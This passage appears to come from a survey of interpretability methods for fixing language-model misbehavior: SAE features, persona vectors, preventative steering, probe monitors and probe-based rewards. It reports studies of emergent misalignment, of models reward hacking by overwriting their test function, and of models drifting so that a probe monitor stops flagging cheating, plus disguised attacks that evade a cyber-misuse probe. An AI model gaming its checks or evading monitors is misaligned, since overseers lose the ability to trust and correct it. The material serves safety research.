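The retraining did not use these features. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct examples, four per step. After 35 steps, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned with secure code as the examples and 0.5% with good health advice. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the unrelated examples had mostly stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects.

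The feature was more useful as an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A developer who noticed the rise could clean the data before the model started giving misaligned answers. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehavior looked like and could compare the model before and after a brief, narrow fine-tuning.

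OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, searched for features whose activation had fallen. Steering up the feature that had fallen most brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. That feature is normally most active where the assistant's reply begins. Many of the features that restored good behavior did little to cause bad behavior when researchers steered them down in the original model. A search for causes of misalignment could therefore have missed some of the best places to correct it.

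### Features chosen by their estimated effect

A feature can become much more active during fine-tuning without affecting the answers. To avoid choosing such features, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, estimated how much each feature had contributed to a particular answer. Let $a$ be the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$, and $g$ the gradient of the loss on the answer. The estimate is

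$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

Multiplying a feature's distance above its average activation by the amount each unit lowers the loss approximates how much less likely the answer would become if the feature returned to its average value. Suppose one feature is 5 units above average and each unit lowers the loss by 0.01, for an estimate of 0.05. Another is only 1 unit above average, but that unit lowers the loss by 0.5. Ranking by activation would put the first feature higher, although the second contributes ten times as much.

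Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed this score for bad and good answers to the same prompts and ranked features by the difference. They used 35 pairs of answers for a model with emergent misalignment and 148 pairs for a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, the top 100 features by estimated effect included more that could reduce the bad behavior than the top 100 by change in activation, and had a larger average effect. For the first model, they also show the typical effect of steering with random features, a comparison that few such reports include.

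One feature ranked first in both cases and is most active on emotionally charged political writing. Steering unaffected models with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%. These figures do not measure how well steering with the feature corrects these problems.

The method is practical because it needs only the faulty model, but it may not be the best way to choose a correction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that their score finds features that did cause an answer, while the gradient alone is better for finding features that could cause one. Someone who wants to steer toward good answers presumably wants features that could cause them, but the experiments didn't include a ranking by gradient.

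### Persona vectors during and after training

Anthropic's *persona vectors* are mean-difference directions for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to compute one from only a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can use the vector to monitor a model, or subtract it while the model generates text. They can also add it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, a method called *preventative steering*.

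Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning can limit how much of the trait the weights learn. Suppose the fine-tuning examples reflect a trait level of 10 and the model starts at 0. Without steering, the weights have to learn all 10. If the vector supplies 7, the weights need to learn only 3, and the model stays at 3 after the developer removes the vector. Subtracting 7 during training would instead require the weights to learn 17.

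Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested whether preventative steering affects a model's refusals. They fine-tuned three models on data that shows sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the trait score to between 89% and 100%. The table gives results for adding the steering vector at the highest strength they tried. The last column shows how often the models trained on hallucination data complied with harmful HarmBench requests, without and with the vector.

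| Model | Sycophancy remaining | Hallucination remaining | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9% | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8% | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4% | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination, possibly in part because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had damaged refusals. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on that data and with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The vector may therefore have prevented damage rather than made the model safer than it was originally. Tang and colleagues didn't measure refusals in the original models or add a random vector during training, so it isn't clear how much of the effect depends on this particular direction.

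With sycophancy, the side effects were smaller and less consistent. Llama's compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe prompts from another benchmark, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%, while the score on a third benchmark improved. Accuracy on MMLU hardly changed in any of these tests, so a check of general ability would not have revealed the changes. But each result comes from a single run.

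Subtracting the vectors during generation lowered the traits below 6% and mostly left the text coherent, though the coherence score fell to 40% for hallucination in Llama. Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors from the original models, where the traits were already weak, so these results can't be fairly compared with those of preventative steering.

The timing of an intervention can matter as much as its location. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on identical responses with the speaker described as either reckless or cautious. Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences in activations and fixed them before any fine-tuning on bad advice. The table compares several ways of using these directions to reduce misalignment.

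| Correction | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them from the activations throughout fine-tuning | misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% with random directions |
| Remove them from the gradient, so that weights can't change along them | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% without this restriction |
| Remove them from the activations after fine-tuning | 36% of the misalignment disappears | no reduction with random directions |
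| Edit them out of the weights after fine-tuning | the tendency remains | – |

Adding the directions to the original model also made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The diagnosis therefore meets the usual standards of a causal test, but of the corrections based on it, one worked completely, one worked partly and several failed. After one of the weight edits, an equally small dose brought the misalignment back, and about 97% of the relevant direction had re-formed inside the subspace that Nadaf had cleared.

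The random control is less strict than it looks because random directions normally carry much less of the activation, so removing the same number of them is a smaller change. The successful correction also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give, and adherence fell from 90% to 0%. This does no harm here, but it leaves open whether the method can prevent a narrow lesson from spreading without also blocking the lesson itself. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in a smaller model, where steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The example with trait levels would predict such an increase.

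### Probes that trigger an outside action

An accurate reading of a model's internal state can be useful even if nobody knows how to use it to edit the model. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. If a probe's score exceeds a threshold, the surrounding system can intervene instead of letting Gemini continue, without changing the model. The probe only has to distinguish requests for help with attacks from harmless requests, including requests that differ from its training examples.

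In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a simple probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99.1% of the attacks inside long prompts. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and the other 99,900 tokens of the prompt score −1, the average is −0.989, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged over short windows of ten tokens and used the highest average, which in this example is 10. Their chosen probe, which also weights the tokens within each window, missed 3.0% of these attacks, although they had trained it on short prompts.

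Kramár and colleagues also compared the probe with a language model prompted to do the same job. On a combined error measure that penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily, the probe scored 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 2.04%, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Letting Flash decide the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone, although the statistical uncertainty was large. When another model disguised the attacks as parts of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The researchers report that their findings informed a successful deployment, but they give no figures on how much misuse it prevented.

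### Probe readings as a training signal

Developers can also use a probe's reading to train the model, for example by penalizing responses that the probe flags. The model may then learn to avoid being flagged without giving up the behavior it was flagged for. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and learns from the rewards they earn. On coding problems, the model could earn the full reward by overwriting the function that tests its code.

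Penalizing the responses that a probe flagged didn't stop most runs from learning this trick. To see why, Wong and colleagues gave the same response $y$ to the trained model and the original one, and compared the probe's scores:

$$\text{drift} = p\big(a_{\text{trained}}(y)\big) - p\big(a_{\text{original}}(y)\big),$$

where $a$ stands for the activations and $p$ for the probe. The model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe had missed from the start, when drift was still small. Later the drift became negative, which means the model's activations had changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. By that stage, training had partly spoiled the diagnosis.

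Discarding the flagged responses instead of penalizing them prevented this drift completely, but the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe missed. A better probe, trained on cheating from three earlier runs, prevented cheating when Wong and colleagues repeated those runs. It also suppressed cheating in new runs, but the average drift in the new runs was −0.32, so the probe was becoming less reliable even while the model appeared to behave well.

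Wong and colleagues then tried an improved procedure on two other tasks, which discarded flagged responses, used a lower threshold for the probe and included easier problems. In medical chats, where the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, the procedure lowered the rate of such answers by 22.4 points and performance by 1.2 points. In biographies, where the model had learned to add invented details, the rate fell by only 9 points. The probe recognized only about 30% of the cases that arose during training. A language model that judged the biographies without access to activations lowered the rate by 86.2 points.

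Training on a probe's reading worked better in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers trained probes to find probable factual errors in Gemma-3-12B-IT's answers. When a probe flagged a claim, the model had to keep, withdraw or correct it. Other probes scored the result, and these scores became part of the reward.

Prasad and colleagues instead read the reward from a frozen copy of the original model. The model in training can earn a higher reward by changing its text, but not by changing how its own activations represent that text. After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. The model could still have learned to write text that misleads the probes, but Prasad and colleagues found that learning the intended behavior was easier in this case.

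The full system reduced factual errors by 58%. Only 10 of those points came from the trained model making fewer errors by itself, while 35 came from showing the model its corrections as it wrote the rest of the answer, and 13 from the corrections themselves. The untrained model, with the same error-detecting probes and inserted corrections, reduced errors by about 31%. Much of the benefit therefore came from using the probes to detect errors and trigger corrections, which needs no change to the weights. The same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the probes' training data and judged the final results, so any errors in its judgment could affect both.

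The probes also made training much cheaper. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800, compared with $344,000 for having Gemini check every claim with web search. This saving could make probe rewards attractive, but their long-term reliability is uncertain. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) proposes using probe scores in training as future work, but does not establish how well the probes would work against a model that tries to evade them.

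### How practitioners move from explanation to steering

When people have both an explanation and a way to steer a model, they may treat a successful correction as confirmation of the explanation. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) observed eight machine learning researchers and engineers debugging CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image made CLIP misclassify it. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it predict a lower-status job.

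The participants first saw a ranked list of SAE features that had contributed to the prediction. They could inspect images that activate each feature, but they couldn't change anything. Then they received a slider that rescaled a feature's activation from $a$ to

$$a' = a(1+m),$$

so that $m=-1$ switches it off and $m=1$ doubles it. Seven of the eight mainly tried switching off suspicious features, and two also tried strengthening useful ones. Six said afterwards that they trusted the explanations because they had seen the model respond. Before steering, those who expressed strong trust had based it on how plausible the explanations seemed.

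All eight participants corrected both errors, but in 3 of the 16 corrections the participant had not identified the responsible feature. One person fixed the error caused by written words on the fourth try without recognizing what the problem was. Trial and error can therefore correct an error without a correct diagnosis, much as an optimizer can find a successful edit at a random site.

Three participants warned that a correction might not carry over to other images, and three warned that changing one feature could affect other features. Two feared that strong steering would harm the model's general performance. One suggested showing a global score next to the slider, so that users could weigh a local improvement against damage elsewhere. The study didn't test such a score, and its tasks had causes that were easy to see in the images. Participants always steered the model after seeing the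 explanations, so practice could also explain some of the change in how they reasoned.

### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose a checklist for research meant to be useful in practice. Under the checklist, researchers should name a specific problem and a user, carry out the proposed action themselves, and test it on realistic models and data. The action should beat standard methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, work in other settings, and leave the model's other abilities intact. Comparing interpretability methods only with each other is not enough, because they may all be worse than a good prompt.

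In OpenAI's experiments with persona features, steering and brief retraining both reduced misalignment, but the results don't establish whether steering needs less data or causes fewer side effects than retraining. A direct test would start from the same misaligned model and compare steering, a corrective prompt, ordinary fine-tuning and fine-tuning at the diagnosed site, with random-location controls for both the steering and the fine-tuning.

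Sceptics doubt that interpretability would win many such comparisons. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford website, lists their objections: training SAEs is more art than science, SAEs lose to simple baselines on AxBench, and advanced methods often add little to plain data analysis. Orgad and colleagues concede that many lines of research lack decisive evidence that they outperform the alternatives, but reply that the field is young and some results already meet their standard. They cite model editing and Anthropic's analysis of internal activations during a safety audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, an audit can influence a decision about a model without correcting the model, so the second example supports a different use of interpretability.

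Published cases also can't show how often a diagnosis leads to a good correction. Laboratories choose which cases to write up, and a feature that explained nothing or a probe that failed in testing may never appear in a paper. If a team reports two successes, the reader can't tell whether it tried two diagnoses or fifty. Estimating the success rate would require laboratories to record each diagnosis before attempting the correction and to publish every outcome.
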